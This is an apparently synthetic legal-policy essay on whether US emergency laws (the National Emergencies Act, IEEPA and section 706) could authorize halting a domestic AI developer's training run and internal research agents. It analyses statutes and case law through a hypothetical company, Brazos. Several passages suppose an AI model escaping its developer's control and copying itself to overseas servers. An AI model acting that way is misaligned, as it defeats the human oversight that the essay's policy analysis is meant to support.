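# Using Existing US Emergency Laws to Halt Domestic AI Development

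## What would a government have to stop, and which emergency laws might let it?

Emergency laws in the United States give the president extra powers during a crisis, usually after a formal declaration that one exists. Many grew out of wars and disputes with foreign states, and Congress has not written one for a crisis in which an American company is building an artificial intelligence (AI) system that officials believe is dangerous. A president who wanted to stop such a company quickly would issue a halt order, a binding instruction to stop training, using or serving an AI model, and would have to base it on a law written for another purpose. Three candidates are the National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 and section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934.

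Whether any of the emergency laws would be enough depends on what physical activity the government wants to stop. Halting AI covers at least five different activities, which differ considerably in who can see them from outside and who would be subject to the order.

### The five acts of a halt

Start with the training run. An AI model of the current kind is, on disk, a very large file of numbers called weights. Combined with the model's architecture (the fixed plan of calculations that uses the numbers), the weights are the whole working model, according to a footnote in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Training is the process that sets them. Chips work through enormous quantities of text and other data, measure how far the model's output misses, nudge the weights to shrink the miss, and repeat this for weeks or months. No single machine can do it, so developers use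 a compute cluster, a large group of linked AI chips that usually sits in one data center. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the need for a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000 chips. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international ban on the largest training runs.)

Someone can stop a training run by ending the job or cutting the power. But developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights, throughout training, so anyone with the last checkpoint and enough chips can resume the run. Companies sometimes pause training themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said a security breach forced the company to pause its model training.

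A company's internal use of a finished model is much harder to detect. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, only a few chips by Barnett's estimate, and the company's own staff are often the first to run it. Some of that use now consists of research agents, copies of the model that write code and run experiments for long stretches with little supervision. Barnett is particularly worried about these agents because a model that can automate AI research could advance the field quickly without another large training run. An order that froze only the training cluster could leave them running. Stopping them means killing their processes and cutting off employees' access, on chips that may or may not be in the same building as the training run. Outsiders would not notice whether this had happened. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes information as flowing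 only outward from the company, and only when the company chooses. Officials who order the agents stopped must therefore either put inspectors inside the company or trust its report that it has complied.

Public access is the easiest thing to stop. Customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The company can therefore end access by switching off the service, as Anthropic did for all users of two models within hours of a Commerce Department order in June 2026. Anyone with an account can check that the service is down. Switching it off does not stop training runs or agents inside the company.

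The government would also have to stop anyone from transferring the weights. Barnett puts the leading openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take less than 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line running at full speed. Copying leaves the original in place, so a theft or secret backup may not be obvious. To prevent a transfer, the government has to monitor or cut the network connections and take control of the storage before anyone makes a copy. Ordering the company to delete the weights is a weak substitute, because ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and checkpoints, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Barnett is thinking mainly of one country proving deletion to another, which is harder than proving it to American inspectors in the US, but those inspectors would still depend heavily on staff being honest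 about where the copies went.

Last, the government has to keep the same work from continuing on other chips or under another developer. The company could load its latest checkpoint onto chips rented from a cloud provider, or the owner of the idle cluster could lease it to a developer with the same plans. Distributed training, which splits one run across several smaller sites, would make the move harder to spot. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools for preventing this by how ready they are. Data center controls, such as kill switches for chips, get the highest grade. Software that monitors what the chips are computing gets the lowest, which means it lacks even a functional prototype. If these grades are right, officials can keep a cluster shut down far more reliably than they can let it run and verify that the work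 is harmless. An emergency halt would therefore be blunter, and more disruptive to others who share the cluster, than officials might want.

Barnett and colleagues divide a halt into restricting training, restricting inference (the running of a finished model) and restricting post-training (the further training that adapts a model after its main run). That division is sensible for an engineer but too coarse for a lawyer. Internal use and public access are both inference and may run on the same chips, but public access involves paying customers, some of them abroad, while internal use may involve nobody outside the company. Barnett and colleagues also judge that shutting down AI systems that have not spread beyond data centers is technically fairly simple, so the main obstacle on the first night of a halt is probably legal authority rather than engineering.

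### An example company

Suppose a US corporation called Brazos trains its AI models in a data center in Texas. Some of its investors and researchers are foreign. It sells access to its current model to customers in the United States and overseas. A larger successor is halfway through training, and several thousand copies of the current model work inside the company as research agents, designing and testing improvements to that successor. Officials conclude that the work is close to producing something Brazos cannot control. As far as anyone knows, no foreign government is involved. The government wants to stop the training run and the research agents tonight.

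Brazos has many foreign connections, but they don't closely match what the government wants to stop. The foreign customers use the public service, which the government isn't trying to stop tonight. The foreign investors own part of the company, but the government would have to argue that this gives them an interest in a particular training run. The foreign researchers are closer to the danger because they work on the run and with the agents every day, but so do their American colleagues, and sending the foreigners home would leave the chips running. The order also has to cover the weights and rented compute, in addition to the two things the government wants stopped tonight. Otherwise, Brazos could be training again elsewhere within days.

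### Why the president needs a statute

A private company such as Brazos has to obey a president's order to stop only if the power behind the order comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court enforced this rule in the *Youngstown* steel case of 1952. The Constitution offers little help in an emergency. According to *National Emergency Powers*, a report by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, the Constitution makes no allowance for suspending any of its provisions, apart from the clause on habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Courts can also review what a president does with emergency powers.

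The penalty for defying an order depends on the statute behind it. Under IEEPA, in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, a person who willfully violates an order faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The same chapter protects anyone who complies in good faith from being sued for it, which would matter to a company that had to break contracts with its customers at short notice. The penalties for defying an order under section 706, in the U.S. Code at title 47, section 606, date from 1951 and are much lighter. A corporation faces a fine of at most $5,000 and an individual at most a year in prison, with heavier sentences only for people who intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The fine would be too small to deter an AI company, though the prison term might deter its executives.

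Stretching a statute means reading its general words to cover a case that Congress did not have in mind. This is not automatically unlawful, and Congress uses broad words in emergency laws partly because it cannot foresee the emergencies. But the further the new use is from the law's original purpose, the greater the risk that judges will reject it. For example, in 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, whose list of powers includes regulating imports but never mentions tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorize tariffs, as Hickey (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*.

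### Three laws with other purposes

Congress passed the *National Emergencies Act* (1976) after committee investigations found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The act ended the powers that rested on those emergencies and set rules for declaring, renewing and ending new ones. It gives the government no power over companies, so it could not halt AI development by itself. A president who declares an emergency must still name the other statutes that the government will use.

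IEEPA followed in 1977, as part of the same effort to limit presidential emergency powers, and it is the law behind most American economic sanctions. Its main power lets a president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has some interest. The president can use it only to meet a threat whose source is wholly or in substantial part outside the United States. Both requirements are an awkward fit for Brazos, because the company is American and the training run is in Texas.

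Section 706, the oldest of the three, covers communications. The 1934 version dealt with radio. In January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, Congress added powers over wire communication, and in 1951 it rewrote the radio powers to cover equipment that an enemy could use for navigation. The section lets a president close certain stations and facilities or put them under government control. Brazos's data center sends and receives data over wires, so the wording has some bearing on it. But Congress was concerned with the signals a facility sends out, and the danger at Brazos comes from the computation inside the building.

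### An early survey of the question

In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, published *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what the executive branch could do about advanced AI under existing laws. The paper defines a full system of oversight as tracking and licensing hardware, the creation of leading models and their spread. It concludes that such a system would almost certainly need new legislation, though parts of it might be possible under existing laws.

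They then ranked the candidates by likely usefulness. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for steering industry toward national defense, came first and export controls second. They also considered IEEPA particularly promising. They listed Section 706, which they call § 606(c) after its place in the U.S. Code, among the less promising authorities and marked it as unlikely to be used.

The survey's ranking does not settle whether these laws could support a halt. Its "no" was for licensing a whole industry, which takes years and covers every company, whereas an order against Brazos names one company and may only need to hold for a few weeks. IEEPA got a good mark, and Bullock and colleagues describe it as already in use for AI, but they were referring to a plan to make cloud companies identify and report on their foreign customers. That is an ordinary use of a law about foreign dealings,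 and it is weak evidence that IEEPA reaches an American developer's work on its own premises. They also reasonably declined to estimate how well any of these powers would hold up in court, because too much would depend on the details of the order.

Events in 2026 tested part of this ranking. The tariff ruling showed that the Supreme Court will enforce limits on IEEPA even when a president has declared an emergency. When the government acted against Anthropic that June, it used export controls.

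## What does declaring a national emergency allow by itself?

Declaring a national emergency over AI does not by itself give the president any power over Brazos. Congress has written well over a hundred statutory powers that the government can use only during a national emergency, and the NEA is the procedure for bringing them into use. Thallam (2024), in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, compared these powers to tools in a vault when addressing a Senate committee. The NEA locked the vault, gave the president the key and gave Congress a way to take it back.

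### From proclamation to renewal

Under the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* chapter, the president declares an emergency by proclamation or executive order, sends the declaration to Congress immediately, and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of official acts. Statutes that depend on a national emergency have no effect until a president has specifically declared one.

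Under 50 U.S.C. § 1631, officials may not use an emergency power until the president specifies the legal provision that grants it, either in the declaration or in a later executive order. Before 1976, presidents did not have to do this, and a single proclamation could keep many powers available for decades.

Neither step would delay a halt much. Most declarations also serve as the first order under the statute they name. That is why so many titles in *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, resemble the oldest one, "Blocking Iranian Government Property". A president with a sound legal basis for stopping Brazos could declare the emergency, name the statute and order the halt in one document, and sign it immediately.

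Declaring an emergency imposes only light duties on the president and the agencies. They must keep a file of the emergency orders they issue and send copies to Congress, and the president must report every six months on what the emergency has cost. The emergency ends on its first anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends that notice to Congress. Presidents have renewed the Iranian emergency this way since 1979. According to the Brennan Center's list, a second Iranian emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but presidents have kept renewing it.

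### How Congress lost its veto

As Congress first wrote the act, simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency by passing a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The Supreme Court made that unworkable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives had voted to overturn their decision under a law that allowed it to. The Court held that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing legislation through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

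The NEA's concurrent resolution had the same defect. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and presidents will usually veto attempts to end emergencies they declared. Justice Gorsuch called the result "a one-way ratchet" at the Supreme Court's November 2025 hearing on the tariffs (Kranz, 2026, *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court*).

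Congress tested the new arrangement in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Majorities in both houses voted to end it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, gives the votes as 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate, both short of two-thirds. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on January 20, 2021, his first day in office. Trump reinstated it four years later, on his first day back. A joint resolution has ended at least one emergency, the one for COVID-19 in April 2023, but only because Biden was willing to sign it.

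If a president based a halt on an emergency declaration, Brazos could not count on Congress to lift it, even if most members thought the president had overreacted. The bigger risk to the halt would be a new president, who could end the emergency with a signature, also ending the powers that depend on it.

### What counts as an emergency

The NEA doesn't define "national emergency". According to Kranz, it also requires no particular findings of fact and makes no provision for judicial review. Presidents have used this freedom. Goitein (2025) reports in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low when Trump declared the border emergency in 2019. He told reporters at the time, "I didn't need to do this." In January 2025 he declared an energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy, while his administration worked to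 block new wind farms.

Courts have mostly avoided ruling on whether an emergency is real. Diamond (2026) writes in *One Emergency After Another* that they often treat a direct challenge to a declaration as a "political question", one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. An AI declaration would probably be easier to defend than the two just described, because the president could point to researchers, company executives and members of Congress who have publicly warned of the danger.

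Judges have been much more willing to review what a president does after declaring an emergency. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded the statute he relied on. It had earlier struck down President Biden's cancellation of student debt, which relied on the COVID-19 emergency, for the same reason. An emergency can remain in effect after such a ruling. On March 24, 2026, about a month after the tariff ruling, Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year.

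This kind of review has a gap because, by Diamond's count, nearly 100 emergency provisions have no condition except the declaration, so a court that won't examine the declaration may have nothing left to examine. Diamond wants judges to look harder when they suspect bad faith, and cites a judge who blocked the president from taking control of Oregon's National Guard because the stated reasons were "untethered to facts". But that is a proposal for what courts should do, and the judge in the Oregon case applied the conditions in a National Guard statute rather than the NEA. The gap would matter less for a halt under IEEPA, which has its own conditions.

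### How many emergencies, and how many powers

In 1973 a Senate committee that had set out to study only the Korean War emergency was appalled to find four national emergencies in force: a banking emergency from 1933, the Korean War one, and two that President Nixon had declared over a postal strike and the balance of payments. According to Thallam, the committee's members went on to identify 470 provisions of law that gave the executive emergency powers. The powers based on the four emergencies lapsed in September 1978, two years after the National Emergencies Act became law.

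The Brennan Center's list of June 24, 2026 has 91 declarations under the National Emergencies Act, and its notes indicate that at least 47 were then in force. Another six orders could bring the total to 53, but the list shows no renewals for them, so they may have lapsed or may only extend older emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, from the spring of 2026, gives a similar figure. In October 2019 there were 34 emergencies, all but three of them based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019). Most of these emergencies are the basis for economic sanctions against foreign governments, armed groups and criminals. No title on the Brennan Center's list mentions AI.

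The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018, updated periodically) currently lists 150 powers that a declaration can unlock. A president can unlock 137 of them alone, and the other 13 need a declaration by Congress. The 2019 edition listed 136, and the Cato Institute reports that presidents had apparently never used nearly 70 percent of them.

Apart from IEEPA and section 706, no power on that list looks like a plausible basis for an order to a private computing operation. Many of the powers concern the government's own money, staff and contracts. Presidents have used them to call up military reservists after September 11, 2001, to suspend wage rules on federal construction contracts after Hurricane Katrina, and to move military construction funds to the border wall. Others apply to one kind of private property. Under the emergencies over Cuba and Russia, for example,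 officials can control the movement of ships, but that power would not reach chips that Brazos keeps on land.

The Defense Production Act, which came first in the 2024 survey by Bullock and colleagues, has a limited place on the list. Diamond describes a waiver in the act that requires only a declared emergency. The waiver lifts restrictions on the president's authority to direct investment into domestic industry, so it would be more useful for building a data center than for closing one. The act's better-known power, to make companies put government orders first, does not require an NEA declaration.

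In its review, the Cato Institute looked for the emergency powers that a president could most easily abuse. It singled out the Communications Act, which a president might use to seize the country's communications networks, and IEEPA, which allows a president to freeze Americans' assets. It would probably also have singled out a third law if one gave a president obvious power over private companies.

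### A power plant in Michigan

The energy emergency shows how a declaration can be confused with a legal duty. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to retire its J.H. Campbell coal plant on May 31, 2025. Eight days earlier, the Department of Energy ordered it to keep the plant running. The department has since renewed the order repeatedly, and complying with it for the first 90 days had a net cost of $53 million.

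The company lost control of its plant because of orders the Department of Energy issued under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, not because the president had declared an emergency. That section lets the department deal with electricity shortages and similar emergencies. Kranz points out that the department can use it without a presidential declaration, and that a declaration alone is not enough. The department's officials still cited the energy emergency in their orders.

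Trump's declaration did serve as an instruction to his own agencies to look for every emergency power they could lawfully use, and they did. The Interior Department, for instance, set up fast-track environmental reviews for fossil fuel and mining projects. An AI declaration could prompt a similar search across the government, but officials would still have to find a statute that covers Brazos. Section 202(c) is a poor candidate because an order under it has to respond to a problem with the electricity supply, and the danger at Brazos comes from what the chips are computing.

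### Who can declare one

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said on the Senate floor that "in my view AI is a national emergency". His office went further in its press release, which Targeted News Service carried under the title "Sanders Declares a National Emergency on AI". No vote followed the speech. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that the speech changed no law and that only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the NEA.

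Sanders was asking Congress for "immediate and bold action", by which he meant passing his own bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) also quotes him urging his colleagues to act with a sense of urgency. He was not really trying to use the NEA, and a senator can urge Congress to pass a bill without calling the problem an emergency.

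Congress can declare a national emergency, and 13 of the powers in the Brennan Center's guide are available only if it does. A congressional declaration is of little use for halting AI development, though, because a Congress with enough votes to declare an AI emergency by law, over a veto if necessary, could order the halt directly.

### The morning after a bare declaration

Suppose the president signs a proclamation declaring advanced AI a national emergency. The proclamation describes the danger at length and names Brazos, but the only law it cites is the National Emergencies Act (NEA). The White House sends it to Congress and the Federal Register the same night.

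The declaration is almost certainly valid, because it followed the procedure and the law does not define an emergency. When Brazos's lawyers read it at 9 a.m., they find that it requires nothing of the company. The president has not specified any other provision of law, so under section 1631 no official may use an emergency power. The NEA has no penalties for companies, because it places no duties on them. Brazos may lawfully continue the training run and keep its several thousand research agents running, even if an official calls and tells it to shut down the cluster.

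Brazos might agree to pause the run for a few days. Its directors could take the proclamation as a warning that an order is coming, or its foreign investors could press for a pause. But an engineer who restarted the run that afternoon would break no emergency law. Brazos would probably have no case against the proclamation either, since the proclamation requires nothing of the company and so has not yet done it any legal harm.

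The president could fix the omission the same day by issuing a second order that names a statute. If that statute had nothing to do with computing, such as one that allows the president to call up reservists, the president would gain that power but Brazos could carry on as before. If the president named IEEPA, the government would still have to issue an order under it specifying what Brazos must stop, and the company's lawyers would first ask what foreign threat the order was meant to address.

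## Can a danger that arises inside the United States count as a foreign threat?

The danger that Brazos may lose control of its own model probably does not count as a foreign threat on its own. IEEPA requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and it limits the president to measures that deal with that threat. Brazos faces some foreign threats, such as another government stealing its weights, but a halt is rarely the obvious answer to them.

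### The wording of section 1701

Section 1701 of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the president use IEEPA's powers to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's national security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must have "its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the president must declare a national emergency over it. Under the section's second paragraph, the powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose", and a new threat needs a new declaration.

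The government should have little trouble showing that the threat is "unusual and extraordinary." Businesses and states that challenged President Trump's tariffs argued that trade deficits had existed too long to be unusual, but that argument would be hard to make about an AI system its developer cannot control.

"Source" is harder because it refers to where a threat comes from, not to where the harm would fall. "Substantial part" means that a threat can also have domestic causes, though the section gives no measure of how much must be foreign. Because the president's action must "deal with" the threat, the president has to name one that is foreign enough and that stopping Brazos would address.

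Section 1703 also requires an immediate report to Congress on why the president believes the threat has a foreign source, why the measures are necessary to deal with it, and which foreign countries they concern, if any. For Brazos, the officials drafting the report might have no country to name.

### Why Congress added the limit in 1977

Before IEEPA, presidents relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 to control dealings with wartime enemies. Section 5(b) covered foreign exchange, gold and transfers of credit, but originally excluded credit for transactions wholly within the United States.

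That limit did not last. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea 2024), a history written for Congress, describes how President Franklin Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act in March 1933 to suspend all business at the country's banks for four days. The country was not at war, and most of the transactions were domestic. The outgoing attorney general had thought there was only a "shoe string" of legal authority for such an order. Three days later, Congress approved what Roosevelt had done and extended the act to any national emergency a president declared. The House debated the bill for 38 minutes without copies of it.

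Roosevelt used the act to control consumer credit in 1941. Eisenhower and Kennedy used it to keep up rules against hoarding gold, citing the 1933 bank emergency. In 1968 Johnson used it to limit American companies' investments abroad, citing an emergency that Truman had declared over Korea. In 1977 a House committee called the act "essentially an unlimited grant of authority" over both the domestic and the international economy. The committee also complained that presidents' measures rarely had much to do with the declared emergencies.

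Congress responded by confining the old act to wartime and writing IEEPA for other emergencies. IEEPA kept nearly the same list of powers but added section 1701. The dissenting judges in the Federal Circuit's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), an appeal over the tariffs, noted that the old act had no foreign-source condition and cited a passage in the House committee's report about excluding purely domestic problems. These judges wanted to uphold the tariffs, so they had no reason to make IEEPA look narrower than it is.

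This history weakens a president's case for halting Brazos over a purely domestic danger, because an emergency order closing a Texas data center would look a lot like the domestic controls that Congress was trying to end.

### How courts have read the conditions

Judges have for decades given presidents latitude on whether an emergency is real. In 1975, the appeals court that upheld President Nixon's 10 percent surcharge on imports declined to examine whether he had declared a genuine emergency. In the 2025 tariff cases, the government's lawyers went further and argued that judges could never question a president's claim that a measure deals with an unusual and extraordinary threat.

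In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, three judges of the U.S. Court of International Trade rejected that argument on May 28, 2025. They accepted that the NEA may require nothing more than a declaration. But section 1701 sets conditions, rather than saying that the president may act on "finding" or "determining" that a threat exists. The judges thought they could interpret those conditions as they would any others, though they left it to the president to decide whether the threat was worth dealing with. The reporting rule in section 1703 gives the government some support, since it refers to what the president "believes" about the threat. But that rule only governs what goes into a report, and it seems a weak basis for preventing judges from interpreting section 1701.

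The judges then considered the tariffs that Trump had imposed on Canada, Mexico and China over drug trafficking, which the government's lawyers described as a way to pressure the three countries to act against traffickers. The U.S. Court of International Trade held that such pressure does not "deal with" a threat, because the phrase implies a direct link between a measure and a problem, as when a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river. A tariff on lawful goods intercepts no smugglers and only burdens a country until its government acts against them. The judges reasoned that if this counted as dealing with a threat, a president could justify any use of IEEPA by calling it pressure.

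Higher courts have neither adopted this reading nor overturned it. In August 2025 the Federal Circuit also found the tariffs unlawful, but because IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not extend to them. The dissenters rejected the trade court's view of pressure and thought IEEPA allowed measures "reasonably designed to work as leverage", according to a law firm's summary, *Federal Circuit Affirms That IEEPA Tariffs Are Unlawful* (2025). They would have deferred heavily to the president but still allowed courts some review of the conditions. The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 also rested on the word "regulate", as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains.

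A federal judge in Texas could therefore follow the trade court's reading of "deal with" but would not have to. The tariff cases would help the judge even less on the meaning of a foreign source, because the challengers never disputed that point.

The disagreement about leverage could matter for AI. Suppose a president halted Brazos to persuade another government to stop its own developers. The other country's AI program would be a foreign threat, but stopping a company in Texas would not directly affect it. The order would be unlawful under the trade court's reasoning. It might be allowed under the dissenters' reasoning, although the tariffs, unlike this order, put pressure on the countries whose behavior Trump wanted to change.

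### A model that escapes with no foreign help

Suppose the president finds that Brazos's model is close to escaping the company's control, and that no foreign government, company or hacker is involved. Stopping the training run and the research agents would meet the trade court's test because it would deal with the danger directly.

The danger begins in Texas, which makes it hard to call a foreign threat. The president could add that an escaped model might copy itself to servers overseas, but that would be a consequence of the threat and not its source. If the model did copy itself abroad, the overseas copies might well count as a foreign threat. But shutting down the cluster in Texas would not shut them down, so the government would have trouble showing that its order would "deal with" that threat.

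Brazos's foreign researchers also do little to make the threat foreign. An engineering failure does not have a foreign source just because a researcher is a foreign national, though the threat would be at least partly foreign if one of them were sabotaging the run for another government. Foreign investors could matter to IEEPA's separate requirement of a foreign interest in the property, but owning shares does not make them the source of the danger.

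This finding comes closest to what officials fear in the Brazos example, but it is also the most likely to fail in court.

### A foreign state that copies the model

A foreign intelligence service that is trying to steal Brazos's weights is plainly a foreign threat. Halting training would keep the spies from stealing a finished version of the half-trained successor, but it would do nothing to protect the current model's weights, which already exist. To protect those, the government would do better to order Brazos to disconnect the storage or tighten its security.

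The government could compare such an order to the travel limits in *Regan v. Wald*, a 1984 case that the U.S. Court of International Trade discussed. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba that kept hard currency from the Cuban government. Those limits also restricted Americans to keep something valuable out of foreign hands. But the travelers would have spent their money in Cuba, whereas Brazos is trying to keep its weights to itself. A judge might reasonably ask why the government was stopping work at Brazos, the victim, instead of stopping the theft.

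A foreign state can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by sending the public service a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This threat is just as foreign, but a halt is a poor remedy for it. Because the copying depends on access to the public service, the natural remedy is to cut off the accounts responsible, or the whole service if Brazos cannot identify them. Outsiders cannot send questions to a model that is still in training or to the research agents inside the company, so stopping both would not stop the copying of the current model.

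The most promising finding probably combines theft with loss of control. The president would say that a foreign state is trying to steal the successor and would run it without safeguards, with results that nobody could contain. That threat comes from abroad, it is grave, and leaving the successor unfinished would prevent it. The government would need evidence of an attempted theft, and the halt would be hard to justify once Brazos had secured its weights. If officials kept the run stopped after that because they feared the model itself, they would be using the power for another purpose, which section 1701 forbids.

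### Foreign hackers who use the model

Presidents have used IEEPA against people who carry out malicious cyber activities, as Casey and colleagues note. If hackers abroad were using Brazos's public model to attack American hospitals or power companies, the president could easily show a foreign source. American criminals might be doing the same, but the threat only has to be foreign in substantial part. The government might rely on an existing cyber emergency, although Brazos would argue that AI-assisted attacks are a new threat and need a new declaration.

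The order that fits this threat would cut off the hackers' access to the service. If they were using false names, the government might justify suspending the service for all foreign customers, or for everyone. That would seriously hurt Brazos's business, but it wouldn't stop the training run or the research agents.

To justify stopping the training run, the government would have to argue that the successor will be a better weapon for hackers, which is quite likely true. But hackers cannot use the successor until Brazos finishes and releases it, so the government could wait and restrict its release. The case for stopping the research agents is weaker still, because no hacker has access to them.

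In the Brazos example, then, the two conditions are hard to meet together. A halt suits the domestic danger, which IEEPA probably doesn't cover. IEEPA does cover the foreign dangers, but most of those are better handled by improving security or limiting access.

### How far "substantial part" can stretch

The government could try to get around this problem by arguing that almost any serious AI danger is partly foreign. Brazos is hurrying because it has foreign rivals, foreign governments want its weights, and its chips probably came from factories overseas. Without these foreign factors the danger would be smaller or would arrive later, and Congress chose not to require a wholly foreign source.

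Recent practice gives this argument some support. Trump's trade-deficit emergency was largely about weak American manufacturing, a domestic condition that he traced to foreign trade, and the plaintiffs did not dispute that its source was foreign. The Federal Circuit dissenters called IEEPA an "eyes-open" grant of broad authority and wanted judges to be humble when reviewing a president's predictions. A judge who had read a classified briefing on foreign AI programs might be very reluctant to rule that the danger was purely domestic.

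Under this reading, the foreign-source condition would exclude almost nothing. Most large American industries have foreign rivals, buy foreign parts and own something a foreign spy would want. A president could describe a bank panic as partly foreign because some depositors were moving their money overseas, and could then close the banks much as Roosevelt did in 1933. Courts presume that Congress means an amendment to have a real effect, and the U.S. Court of International Trade has applied that presumption to section 1701. An interpretation that again allowed a closure like Roosevelt's would be hard to reconcile with it.

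The broad reading also treats everything that contributes to a threat as its source. A foreign chip factory contributes to the danger at Brazos in roughly the way a foreign steel mill contributes to the danger of a badly designed bridge, by supplying material for something others designed. Foreign rivalry may explain why Brazos is hurrying, but Brazos still decides what to train and how carefully. Theft by a foreign government is different, because that government is then the source of the threat.

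For these reasons the objection looks stronger than the broad reading when the government relies on chips or rivalry, and much weaker when it relies on theft. Judicial deference also favors the theft argument, because judges defer to presidents most on facts and predictions, such as whether a foreign service is after the weights and how soon it might succeed. They defer much less on what a statute means, which includes whether buying foreign chips gives a threat a foreign "source". A government lawyer drafting the order would much rather cite an intelligence report of an attempted theft than a general argument about an AI race.

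## Can IEEPA reach an American company's own training run?

IEEPA can reach an American company, but it probably can't reach a whole training run just because the company has foreign shareholders and customers. The president can act only on property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If Brazos leases chips from a foreign owner, the president could forbid Brazos to use them. The model's weights and the American-owned chips are much harder to reach.

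This foreign-interest requirement is separate from the foreign-threat requirement. Foreign spies who want to steal Brazos's weights would satisfy the threat requirement, but that would not give them an interest in the weights. The government would still have to find property at Brazos in which a foreign party has an interest.

### The words of section 1702

The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, at 50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(1)(B), lets the president, among other things, "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prevent or prohibit" acts such as acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing or exporting "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". In October 2001 Congress added a power to block such property while an investigation is under way.

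The verbs and the acts easily cover a halt. The president could prohibit Brazos from using its chips and the half-trained successor, which would stop the training run, and from using the current model's weights, which would stop the research agents. Another order could bar any transfer of the weights. Officials could also make the company keep its latest checkpoint for inspectors. The section also lets the president demand records and reports under oath about anything the power covers, which would help officials track the research agents.

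The president could not use IEEPA to take the weights away from Brazos, however. The section allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack on the United States, and only of property belonging to foreigners who had a part in either. At most, officials could freeze the weights while the company kept them. The civil penalty for disobeying is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, which is an awkward fit for a company that trains a model on its own chips and has not sold anything. The criminal penalties are a more serious deterrent.

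The sentence ends by referring to acts "with respect to any property, subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Those words seem to limit the president to people and property within American jurisdiction. Until 2001 they stood at the end of the whole paragraph, where they had that effect. A government lawyer might argue that they now remove the foreign-interest requirement, since read alone they could cover any property in the country. But that reading would make the words about a foreign interest pointless.

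The dispute over Brazos would therefore be about whether the weights and the cluster are property, and whether any foreigner has an interest in them.

### American charities with foreign connections

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury Department used IEEPA to freeze the assets of several American charities it suspected of supporting terrorists. These cases are the best evidence that the government can use the law to shut down a US corporation.

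One was the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in Afghanistan, Kosovo and Syria, among other places. Its lawyers argued that a US corporation is a US citizen and owns all of its property, so no foreigner could have an interest in that property. Easterbrook (2002), in *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill*, rejected that argument for a federal appeals court. Two of the charity's three directors were foreign nationals, and he accepted that foreign directors and shareholders do not make an American corporation foreign. But he thought "interest" included a beneficial interest, which means benefiting from property that someone else formally owns.

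Otherwise, Easterbrook reasoned, Osama bin Laden could have kept his money out of the president's reach by putting it in a trust at an American bank and telling the bank to make it available for al Qaeda's weapons. He thought the important question was "how assets could be controlled and used". Global Relief operated abroad and spent its money for the benefit of foreigners, so IEEPA covered that money.

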